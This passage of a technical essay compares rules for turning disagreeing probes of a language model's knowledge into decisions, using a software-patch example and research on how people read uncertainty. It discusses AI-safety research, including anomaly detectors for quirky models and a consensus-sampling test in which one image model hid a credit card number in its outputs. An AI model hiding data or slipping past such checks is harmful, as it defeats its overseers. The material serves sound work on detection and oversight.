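| Maximin | 1.19 | A's probability of "safe" ÷ C's probability of "unsafe", 0.95 ÷ 0.80 | 9.5 |
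| Minimax regret | 1.35 | Odds at the interval's midpoint, 0.575 ÷ 0.425 | 12.3 |
| Linear pool | 3.65 | Pooled odds, 0.785 ÷ 0.215 | 13.5 |
| Logarithmic pool | 6.4 | Pooled odds, 0.865 ÷ 0.135 | 14.4 |

All the candidates support releasing when $L$ is below 0.25 and withholding when it is above 19. In either case, people can act on the interval without choosing a rule.

The limit rises from 0.25 to 1.19 because maximin uses A's probability instead of C's to evaluate withholding. With two actions, minimax regret is equivalent to acting on the midpoint of the interval, which favours the patch slightly more than maximin does. The linear pool gives a higher limit because it uses the weights, and 80% of the weight is on A and B. The logarithmic pool's limit is higher still because A's 0.95 is so far from an even chance.

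As before, whether C is on the list matters more than which rule is chosen. The highest limit is about 25 times the lowest with C on the list, but only 1.6 times without it.

### What an answer is worth

Abstaining adds a third action. Suppose a person can find out whether the patch is safe at a cost of $c$, in the same units as the other losses, and then takes the right action. The loss is $c$ whatever the answer, so asking is better than both releasing and withholding if

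$$c < \min\{p,\; L(1-p)\}$$

When $L$ is 3, the linear pool gives an expected loss of 0.785 for withholding and 0.645 for releasing, so under this pool abstaining is justified if its loss is at most 0.645.

| Rule, at $L$ = 3 | Action if nobody can be asked | Most it would pay for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most cautious candidate | Withhold | 0.20 |
| Logarithmic pool | Release | 0.41 |
| Linear pool | Release | 0.645 |
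| Maximin | Withhold | 0.95 |
| Minimax regret | Withhold | 0.95 |

The most cautious candidate, C, justifies spending the least on checking. C assigns a high probability to the patch being unsafe, so anyone who adopts that probability has little reason to check. A guardrail that uses the most cautious candidate will therefore tend to reject good patches without review.

Maximin's 0.95 is too high. At this $L$, no single probability could justify accepting a loss of more than 0.75 to abstain. The random choice described earlier, releasing the patch with probability 1/4, already limits the expected loss to 0.75, so a maximin follower who is willing to randomise should accept no more than that to abstain.

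For a given $c$, the condition divides the values of $p$ into three ranges. Withholding the patch is best if $p$ is below $c$, releasing it is best if $p$ is above $1 - c/L$, and asking is best in between. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the same split in medicine, where having a test available replaces one treatment threshold with two. When $c$ is 0.5, the range for asking runs from 0.5 to 0.83. Staging was the best action over the same range earlier because it also had a fixed loss of 0.5.

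Abstaining whenever the candidates disagree is therefore a poor policy. Disagreement is a reason to ask when the candidates fall on both sides of the threshold for acting. At an $L$ of 0.1 the candidates still range from 0.20 to 0.95, but releasing is the better choice under all of them, and a perfect answer is worth only 0.02 under the linear pool. If all three instead gave the patch 0.75 and $L$ were 3, there would be no disagreement, but the answer would be worth 0.75, the maximum at that $L$.

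### When the person can't answer, or waiting does harm

Real auditors make mistakes. Let $e_1$ be the chance that the person approves an unsafe patch and $e_2$ the chance that they reject a safe one. Asking and following the answer then has an expected loss of

$$c + L(1-p)\,e_1 + p\,e_2$$

If both error rates are 10%, the answer is worth up to 0.50 under the linear pool, instead of 0.645. If both are above about 45%, the answer is worth nothing, because releasing the patch without asking has a lower expected loss. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* states the general principle that doctors should not use a test whose result can't change the decision.

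An honest person will usually say they don't know the answer to a question beyond human knowledge. If they can answer 1 question in 10, asking is worth a tenth as much, or about 0.06 for the patch. The rest of the time, people who asked because the report abstained have lost $c$ and still need a rule for choosing between releasing and withholding.

A confident but mistaken person is worse. The formula assumes the person's errors are unrelated to the candidates' errors. If A tracks what people would say, consulting a person may only repeat A's answer, and someone who treats the two as independent will become too confident. Conversely, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) argue in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that a method for reading a model's knowledge can be useful even if it is no more accurate than people, provided its errors differ from theirs.

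Waiting also adds to the loss, because abstaining has the same effect as withholding until the answer arrives. Suppose an audit adds a loss of 0.1, and each day without a good patch adds 0.2 because attackers are already using the security hole. Under the linear pool, an audit lasting $t$ days has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.785 × 0.2 × $t$. A three-day audit is worthwhile, with an expected loss of 0.57, but a four-day audit has an expected loss of 0.73, which is worse than releasing the patch at once. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill, so the threshold for treating changes with the patient's condition. A fixed policy of passing hard cases to a person ignores how the harm from waiting varies.

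### Many small decisions, one shared unknown

The case for averaging over many small decisions and being cautious with single irreversible ones depends on the errors being independent. Averaging minimises the expected loss if the weights are right, and independent errors should roughly cancel over many decisions. But the errors may not be independent, because which candidate tracks the truth may be one unknown that all the decisions share.

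Suppose people release 1,000 patches, each with the same three probabilities, and $L = 3$. If each patch independently had a 21.5% chance of being unsafe, the total loss would be about 645 on average, with a standard deviation of 39. If instead the same candidate is right about every patch, the expected total is about 150 if that candidate is A, 300 if it is B and 2,400 if it is C. The overall average is still 645, but the standard deviation is about 880, and releasing more patches does not make the loss per patch settle near 0.645.

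Releasing all the patches is still best for someone who cares only about the expected total loss. But an organisation that would not survive a loss of 1,000 now faces about a 20% chance of ruin, up from practically zero. Such an organisation could release a quarter of the patches, chosen at random. Its expected total loss would then be 750 whichever candidate is right. That is 105 more than the average loss from releasing them all, but the organisation's survival would no longer depend on C being wrong.

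The forum post *low stakes alignment* makes a related point without mentioning candidate features. Even if no single decision can do much damage, a situation can get worse through many small steps, none of which people understand.

Feedback does more than the number of patches to make averaging safe. If the first released patch turns out to be unsafe, Bayes' rule raises C's weight to 0.74 and lowers the linear pool for the next patch to 0.385, well below the 0.75 needed for release. If C is right, people will probably find out after one or two bad patches instead of 800. The correction can also go wrong. If A is right, there is still a 5% chance that the first patch is bad. Releases would then stop, and if people only learn about patches they have released, releases would not resume.

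Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, divide their tests in a similar way. They study detectors that use a model's internal features to flag unusual behaviour. In one setting, a detector can learn from unlabelled examples of the cases it will face, much as developers might gradually reduce a known problem. In the other, it sees only trusted examples and must catch the unusual behaviour the first time. They conclude that such detectors may be good enough for low stakes, but probably need to improve before anyone relies on them for high stakes.

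### Irreversible decisions and severe errors on both sides

Averaging can still guard against a single irreversible mistake, because a large $L$ makes the linear pool sensitive to candidates with little weight. Suppose $L$ is 1,000 and every candidate except C gives a probability of danger near zero. Under the pool, the patch is withheld if C's weight is above about 0.12%. Making C's description one bit longer could reduce its weight from 0.2% to 0.1% and reverse the decision. Nobody can justify weights that precisely, so it makes sense to be cautious and act as if C's weight might be several times larger.

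The logarithmic pool's sensitivity to extreme probabilities is dangerous at high stakes. If A's probability of danger fell from 5% to one in a billion, the highest $L$ that permits releasing the patch would rise only from 3.65 to about 4.3 under the linear pool, because C's probability still contributes to the average, but from 6.4 to about 46,000 under the logarithmic pool.

Sometimes both errors are severe. An unsafe patch could shut down a hospital's network, while withholding a good one could leave the network open to an attack already under way. If the two losses are equal, $L$ is 1, and the only rule in the first table that withholds the patch is the one that uses the most cautious candidate. That rule is least suited to cases like this because it counts only the harm from an unsafe patch.

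Severe losses on both sides also make an audit cost little relative to a mistake. If every loss is a thousand times larger and an audit costs the same as before, $c$ falls from 0.5 to 0.0005, and at an $L$ of 3 asking is the best action for any probability between 0.0005 and about 0.9998. Anyone with a competent auditor and enough time should use the auditor, whatever values the candidate features give. The choice of rule matters most when the losses are severe and nobody can answer in time.

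If an unsafe patch could do unlimited damage, the threshold for releasing it rises to 1. The linear pool then forbids an action if any candidate with positive weight assigns disaster a nonzero probability, and maximin forbids it if any admitted candidate does. If withholding could also lead to unlimited damage, both actions have infinite expected loss and neither rule can rank them. People could cap the losses, but the choice of cap may then decide the answer. They could also minimise the probability of disaster and ignore its size, which is the same as setting $L$ to 1 when the two disasters are equally bad.

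### A guarantee for risk-averse decisions

Some decision-makers care more about a bad outcome being rare than about the average outcome. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, work out what such a person should be told and how they should act on it. For each case $X$ with right answer $Y$, the person wants an action $a(X)$ and a promised level of utility $\nu(X)$ such that

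$$\Pr\left[u(a(X), Y) \ge \nu(X)\right] \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $u$ is the utility of the action given the right answer and $\alpha$ is the accepted failure rate. The aim is to make the promised level as high as possible on average.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the right report is a prediction set, like those of conformal prediction, that contains the correct answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If the person has only the set and $\alpha$ is below 0.5, the best rule against the worst possible data is to choose the action whose worst utility across the answers in the set is highest. If the set for the patch contains both "safe" and "unsafe", this rule means withholding the patch, because the worst loss is 1 for withholding and 3 for releasing. They also prove a more surprising theorem, that even someone who knew all the true probabilities could do no better for this purpose than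 someone given only a well-designed set.

Their algorithm builds these sets from any model's probabilities, using labelled examples to tune one number. They tested it on chest X-rays with four possible conditions and four actions. A policy that trusted the model's calibrated probabilities had the highest average utility, but it chose "no action" for over 60% of the patients with COVID-19. At an $\alpha$ of 0.02, the algorithm cut this to under 10% and lost less than 5% of the average utility. On film recommendations, at an $\alpha$ of 0.05, the share of badly rated films that were recommended fell by 75%, but average utility fell by 15%. Caution reduced average utility more for films than for X-rays, so the loss has to be measured for each use.

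The guarantee needs labelled examples that are exchangeable with the new case, meaning that the new case is like another draw from the same source. It also holds only on average over cases. Kiyani and colleagues leave guarantees for particular groups, answers and actions to later work, and *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) addresses guarantees for each action. These would be useful for the patch, because people mainly need to know how often the patches they release are unsafe.

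The rule also doesn't depend on how bad a failure would be. If A is right and the patch has a 5% chance of being unsafe, a decision-maker with an $\alpha$ of 0.05 can release it even if an unsafe patch would destroy the whole network. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.001 would prevent this, but the method would then need at least 999 labelled examples to rule out any answer. The method therefore suits frequent decisions with regular feedback and bounded losses, such as hospital triage, better than rare catastrophes.

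If the average is fully calibrated, so that, for example, 78.5% of the patches it rates at 0.785 are safe, it can be taken at face value. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, assume a weaker form of calibration and look for the action with the best worst-case result across every state of the world consistent with it. In general, this means acting on a more pessimistic probability than the forecast. But trusting the forecast is still optimal if it is decision-calibrated, which means that it is right on average within each group of cases that would lead to the same action. For the linear pool, the average probability would have to match the share of safe patches both among those that would be released and among those that would be withheld. Checking this on contested claims requires trusted labels for some of them, so the result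 doesn't justify trusting the average when no such labels exist.

### Consensus sampling

Abstention can also be built into the way several models combine their outputs. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, consider $k$ models, of which at least $s$ are assumed to be safe, without anyone knowing which. Their algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It then accepts the output with probability

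$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities for that output}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities for that output}}$$

If the procedure rejects an output, it tries again, and after $R$ rejections it abstains. An output that only one model would have produced is unlikely to be accepted.

The risk of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. This bound holds for any definition of "unsafe", even one that nobody can check, but it is useful only if at least $s$ models have a very low risk. The bound on abstention holds only if a majority of the models are safe and their probabilities overlap. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by at least 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most $0.9^R$.

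For a yes-or-no claim, we can treat each candidate truth feature as a model that answers "safe" or "unsafe". With an $s$ of 2 and one round, consensus sampling answers "safe" 55% of the time and "unsafe" 7.5% of the time, and otherwise abstains. With four rounds, it answers "safe" 86% of the time and abstains 2% of the time. If C is right, answering "safe" this often is a serious failure, but it doesn't contradict the guarantee, which assumes that two of the three candidates can be relied on. With an $s$ of 1 and one round, it answers "safe" 20% of the time, the same as C's probability, and abstains 75% of the time. Kalai and colleagues note that a single bad model can force it to abstain in this setting. Consensus sampling can behave like a vote or like the most cautious candidate, depending on how many candidates people are prepared to trust.

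In the main illustration of consensus sampling, one of three image sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 attempts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With only 30 attempts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because the bad source stood out by giving its own image a probability of one. Ordinary language models may overlap very little on long outputs, which would make the method abstain nearly all the time.

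The bound applies to each prompt separately, so the risk can accumulate over repeated use. The method also counts every abstention as safe, which is wrong for an urgent patch. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling becomes much weaker when an adversary controls the unsafe models, and proposes a version that identifies and excludes models that are unsafe for a task. With truth features, excluding a candidate that keeps disagreeing with the rest would be risky, since it may be the correct one.

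### A test with quirky models

No published experiment seems to have compared averaging, worst-case reports, intervals and abstention on rival truth features. Hollinsworth and colleagues built layer-averaged detectors that come close to current practice. They would have dropped a layer from the average only if its probe had barely learned the training data, and every layer passed. They don't report a minimum or an interval.

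Mallen and colleagues' models could provide the missing comparison. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each one answers correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and makes systematic errors if it contains the name Bob. In the addition questions, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. A probe trained on Alice's answers could learn either the correct answer or the answer the model will give, because the two are the same in her prompts but can differ in Bob's.

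Probes from middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, while some from later layers followed Bob. The best method, trained only on Alice's easy questions, reached an average AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, compared with 0.87 for a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts and 0.53 for one trained on Bob's. AUROC measures only ranking, so these figures don't show which rule would lead to the smallest losses. Mallen and colleagues point out that a threshold for flagging answers would have to depend on how bad each of the two kinds of error is.

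To compare the rules, researchers could train probes on Alice's easy questions at several layers, and perhaps use Lee and colleagues' method to produce more probes that disagree on Bob's questions. They would keep every probe that passes the checks on Alice's questions, adjust the probes' confidence on those questions, and fix the weights, the admission rule and $\alpha$ before looking at any of Bob's labels. Each rule would then decide whether to accept answers to Bob's hard questions, at values of $L$ from perhaps 0.1 to 100, with the option of obtaining the right answer at a loss of $c$. Because the researchers know the right answers, they could add up each rule's losses.

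Researchers comparing these rules should report losses separately for each model and set of questions, because probe errors are correlated within a model. A thousand questions put to one quirky model mostly show whether that model's probes happened to track the truth. Averaging over all 96 models would favour rules that do well in expectation, while the results for the worst few models would show how much caution reduces large losses.

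The original data need repair because Alice's name marked every normal prompt, so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 of each kind and used different names for training and testing. This made detection harder on most datasets, often much harder. They also found that over 99% of the easy science questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones "false", which would lower any probe's score for reasons unrelated to Bob. Their best detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, so a rule that abstains when a detector flags something unusual might work very well on one model and only moderately well on another.

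Even a clean result would be limited, because the models are small and old, their errors follow simple rules, and Bob's rule for addition is nothing like a widespread human misconception. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) offers a second test that is closer to human opinion. It follows Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with a character's opinion of a film review, using a prompt that calls the character an expert whom everyone copies. With this prompt, most CCS probes on Mistral-7B did no better than chance at identifying the review's real sentiment, although a different way of normalising the activations raised their average accuracy. Probes from both versions of the method would give the reporting rules a set of rival candidates trained without the right answers.

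## What does each report hide from its reader?

The proposed test with quirky models would score each rule by the losses it leads to. But people also use a report to decide what to find out next, and very different kinds of disagreement can produce the same report. The table shows six ways ten equally weighted candidates could rate the claim "this patch is safe".

| Candidates' probabilities | Linear pool | Most cautious | Interval | Abstains because of disagreement? |
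|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 | No |
| Five at 0.98, five at 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.98 | Yes |
| One at 0.98, one at 0.02, eight at 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.98 | Yes |
| Nine at 0.98, one at 0.02 | 0.884 | 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.98 | Yes |
| One at 0.98, nine at 0.02 | 0.116 | 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.98 | Yes |
| Ten at 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.02 | No |

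A linear pool of 0.50 could mean that every candidate gives the patch about a 0.50 probability of being safe, or that half give a probability near 1 and half near 0, in which case half are badly wrong. The interval separates these two cases, but it is the same whether the candidates split evenly, nine rate the patch safe, or nine rate it unsafe. A cautious value of 0.02 fits five of the six rows, so it could mean that every candidate gives a low probability or that only one does.

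Abstention hides which way the candidates leaned. An auditor who receives the patch can't tell whether nine candidates rated it safe or nine rated it dangerous.

### Conflict and shared ignorance

The difference between conflict and ignorance matters most when people can't check the patch itself but can check something related. Suppose candidate F gives the patch a 0.98 chance of being safe and candidate G gives it 0.02, with equal weights. An auditor can check a simpler patch, which F rates 0.90 and G rates 0.10. If the simpler patch proves safe, F's weight rises to 0.9 and the linear pool for the original patch rises from 0.50 to 0.884. Another result like this would raise the pool to 0.97. If F and G had both given the original patch 0.50, the pool would stay at 0.50 however their weights changed.

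If $L$ is 1, releasing and withholding the first patch each have an expected loss of 0.50. In the case of conflict, checking the second patch lowers the expected loss to 0.116, because the pool will then be either 0.884 or 0.116. The check is therefore worth up to 0.384. In the case of shared ignorance it is worth nothing. A correct answer about the first patch would be worth 0.50 in both cases. The linear pool is therefore enough to decide whether to seek a direct answer, but not whether to seek an indirect one.

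The indirect check works only if the candidate that is right about the second patch is also right about the first. With the probes that followed Alice's opinion on companies, a trusted label for one company text would have helped, but more labels for films would not have. Such a label may not exist, but someone who knows about the conflict can look for a question that would settle it.

Shared ignorance requires a different remedy, such as a stronger model or more information in the text the model reads. Matching scores may also hide a disagreement. Candidates D and E both gave 0.5 until someone asked who had written the patch, and then their scores differed sharply.

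### How people respond to ranges

None of this helps if readers misunderstand the report. No study seems to have tested how readers respond to reports built from rival truth features, so the nearest evidence comes from research on official statistics, expert advice and language models' answers.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range lowers public trust only slightly, although scientists often worry that admitting uncertainty will damage it. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, some participants read only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Across the four experiments, adding a range lowered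 trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number.

They also tested 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the rate seem less certain but did not detectably reduce trust.

Readers of an interval report may barely notice how wide the range is. In the second online experiment, the widest range was four times the width of the narrowest, but this had no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed. The researchers suggest that people had no context for judging whether a range was large. Probabilities may be easier to judge, since they all lie between 0 and 1 and an interval of 0.02 to 0.98 covers nearly all of that range. But a reader could easily miss the difference between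 0.57–0.89 and 0.67–0.82, two of the intervals calculated earlier for the patch.

Other studies have also mostly found that the effect on trust is small. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source; 23 of the studies found no effect in either direction. But *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number.

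Researchers disagree about whether prior beliefs affect how people respond to uncertainty. In van der Bles and colleagues' experiment on migration figures, people's attitudes to immigration didn't change their response. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that the response does depend on whether the evidence fits what people already believe. If so, someone who already wants to install the patch may read the same interval differently from someone who doesn't.

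Trust is also a poor measure of a report's quality, because someone who thought a number was exact should trust it less after learning its range. These experiments didn't test whether seeing the range led to better decisions.

### How people respond to conflicting sources

Rival candidates are more like advisers who contradict each other than like one statistician with a margin of error. *Conflictive Uncertainty* distinguishes people's doubt about what is true from their doubt about which source to believe, and such contradictions cause both.

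Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, tested this in three studies. People generally preferred two vague but agreeing messages over two conflicting ones, even when both pairs were equally informative. They also rated the conflicting sources as less credible. The preference was strong when the possible outcome was good, but people split almost evenly when it was bad, and they preferred conflict when a bad outcome was highly probable. Readers might therefore respond differently to the same set of candidates depending on whether the report gives the chance that the patch is safe or the chance that it is dangerous.

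It is unclear whether professionals respond the same way. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked 80 US insurers to set premiums for floods, hurricanes and house fires, based on estimates from two modelling firms. In some scenarios both firms gave a 1% chance of damage. In others, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or one gave 0.5% and the other 2%. One-year premiums were 25% higher for the shared range, and 30% higher for the conflicting estimates, than for the agreed 1%.

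Insurers charged about 4.5% more under conflict than under the shared range, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.45). For fires, they charged 8.3% less under conflict. This is weak evidence that insurers price conflict and vagueness differently, although an earlier study of French actuaries suggested that they do.

Even the 25% increase may not reflect a dislike of uncertainty. The average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who used that average and kept the same markup would also charge 25% more. Cabantous and colleagues tried to correct for this, but their accepted manuscript uses an average expected loss of $1,125 per house, although 1.25% of a $100,000 claim is $1,250.

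The conflict changed what insurers thought of the firms, at least for fires. When the firms disagreed, 44% of insurers agreed that at least one had not done its work well, compared with 15% when both gave 1%. The same suspicion is useful for truth features. If one candidate gives 0.98 and another gives 0.02, at least one is tracking the truth of this claim poorly, but a reader who sees only the average has no reason to suspect either.

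Showing readers the conflict can also mislead them. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating imprecise or conflicting beliefs*, found that people give extra weight to sources that express certainty. But a candidate truth feature may give a probability near 0 or 1 only because its coefficients are large.

### Uncertainty stated by language models

People adjust to how confident a language model seems. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable statements of uncertainty improved users' accuracy and trust. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a finding that people trusted a model more when it expressed moderate uncertainty, so the relation between confidence and trust isn't simple.

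A recent experiment gives more reason for doubt. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants saw one of four displays:

- the answer alone;
- the answer with a single uncertainty score;
- the answer with uncertain words shaded red;
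- a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own uncertainty score.

None of the uncertainty displays made people more accurate. People got 65.7% of the questions right with the answer alone and between 61.7% and 64.8% with an uncertainty display, which was not a significant difference. Shading the words raised people's agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. In every group, people accepted the model's wrong answers about half the time.

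The diagram is the closest of these to a list of candidates with their probabilities, and it reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened the links provided with an answer 31.8% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those who saw the answer alone, and ran a web search 24.7% of the time, compared with 34.2%. But they searched more often when the answer was wrong (33.9%) than when it was right (15.7%), while the group without uncertainty scores showed no such difference.

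A detailed report on truth features could have the same side effect. Someone who has studied ten probabilities may feel they have investigated the claim, although all ten came from the same model's activations. The result may also depend on the quality of the scores. The model produced these itself, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that such scores are often overconfident.

Wording may matter for abstention too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

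### What a fuller report adds

A list of each candidate's probability and weight is the most complete of the simple formats. For the original patch, the list is 0.95 for A (weight 0.5), 0.90 for B (weight 0.3) and 0.20 for C (weight 0.2). A reader can use the list to calculate both pools, the cautious value and the interval, or to see how much the average depends on C's weight.

The list is more useful if each candidate keeps the same name across claims. If readers see that C also disagreed with A and B about a patch that an auditor can check, they know to check that patch first. A series of intervals can't show this because it doesn't identify which candidates disagreed.

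Three candidates are easy to read, but an α-set can contain dozens. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study in which showing people the separate steps of a model's work made them more critical but overloaded them and did not improve their results. Merging near-copies of the same candidate would shorten the list.

A shorter format gives the average with the range: 0.785 (0.20 to 0.95). From these three numbers, a reader can work out the most weight that the lowest figure could have:

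$$\frac{\text{highest} - \text{average}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}} = \frac{0.95 - 0.785}{0.95 - 0.20} = 0.22$$

So at least 78% of the weight is on candidates that give the patch more than 0.20. Few readers will do this calculation, but the system could do it for them.

There is some evidence that readers accept a range better when it comes with a central figure. In van der Bles and colleagues' third experiment, a range alone lowered trust in the number, while a range with a central figure had no significant effect. Some readers will still struggle. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups on breast cancer screening in which a graph with a confidence interval confused less-educated women and lowered their trust in the information. More-educated women generally thought patients should see the graph.

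The average and range together can't distinguish the second and third rows of the table, because the report is 0.50 (0.02 to 0.98) for both. In one row the candidates are split evenly between probabilities near 0 and near 1, while in the other eight of the ten give probabilities near 0.5. Adding the share of weight on candidates that give a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9 would distinguish them. This share is 100% for the even split, 20% when eight candidates are near 0.5, and zero when all ten are.

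The remaining option is to report the range with the rule that decided which candidates to admit. Without the rule, an interval of 0.90 to 0.95 looks like firm agreement, when it may only mean that the system excluded C. But most people won't understand what it means that $\alpha$ was 0.3. It would be clearer to report "0.90 to 0.95, with one excluded candidate at 0.20".

Other fields use short ratings for a similar purpose. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* notes the widespread use of ratings such as "high" or "low" quality of evidence, including by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A rating for truth features could reflect how many of the trusted labels concerned similar claims, although someone would have to decide which claims count as similar.

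For most decisions, reporting the average, the range and the share of confident candidates seems a reasonable compromise. An auditor deciding what to check next needs the full list of candidates and the admission rule.

### Who should set the level of caution?

If the system reports only the most cautious value, the person deciding may add their own caution without knowing that the figure already includes some. Say A and B give the patch 0.95 and 0.90 as before, but C gives it 0.80. When $L$ is 3, releasing requires a probability above 0.75, so all three probabilities are high enough. The system reports 0.80, but a manager who suspects that such figures are usually too optimistic asks for 0.85 to be safe and rejects the patch. The same manager would have released it after seeing the linear pool, which is 0.905.

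This is a strong reason to leave caution to the person deciding. That person also has information the system may not have, such as how long an audit would take or whether attackers are already using the security hole. Those facts determine $L$ and the loss from waiting, and the builder of a general-purpose detector can't know them beforehand.

The person deciding may also have a reason to choose badly. If only C's probability weighs against release, a manager with a deadline can raise $\alpha$ until C is excluded. The easiest protection is to set the admission rule and the release threshold before anyone sees the candidates' probabilities. The manager may also not be the one who suffers if the patch fails. A hospital could reasonably protect its patients by setting a minimum level of caution that staff could raise but not lower.

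The two jobs separate fairly well. The people who build the system should judge whether a probe has passed its checks and whether two probes are copies, because those judgments take technical knowledge and don't depend on the stakes. Deciding how bad an unsafe patch would be is not a technical question. The difficulty is $\alpha$, which belongs partly to both jobs because, on Hill's view, the set of admitted candidates should grow with the stakes.

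The system could report the range at several levels of $\alpha$ and let the decision-maker pick the level that suits the stakes. An automated guardrail has no reader to pick a level when a request arrives, so the people who deploy it would have to set one in advance for each type of request and decide which types to send to a person instead.
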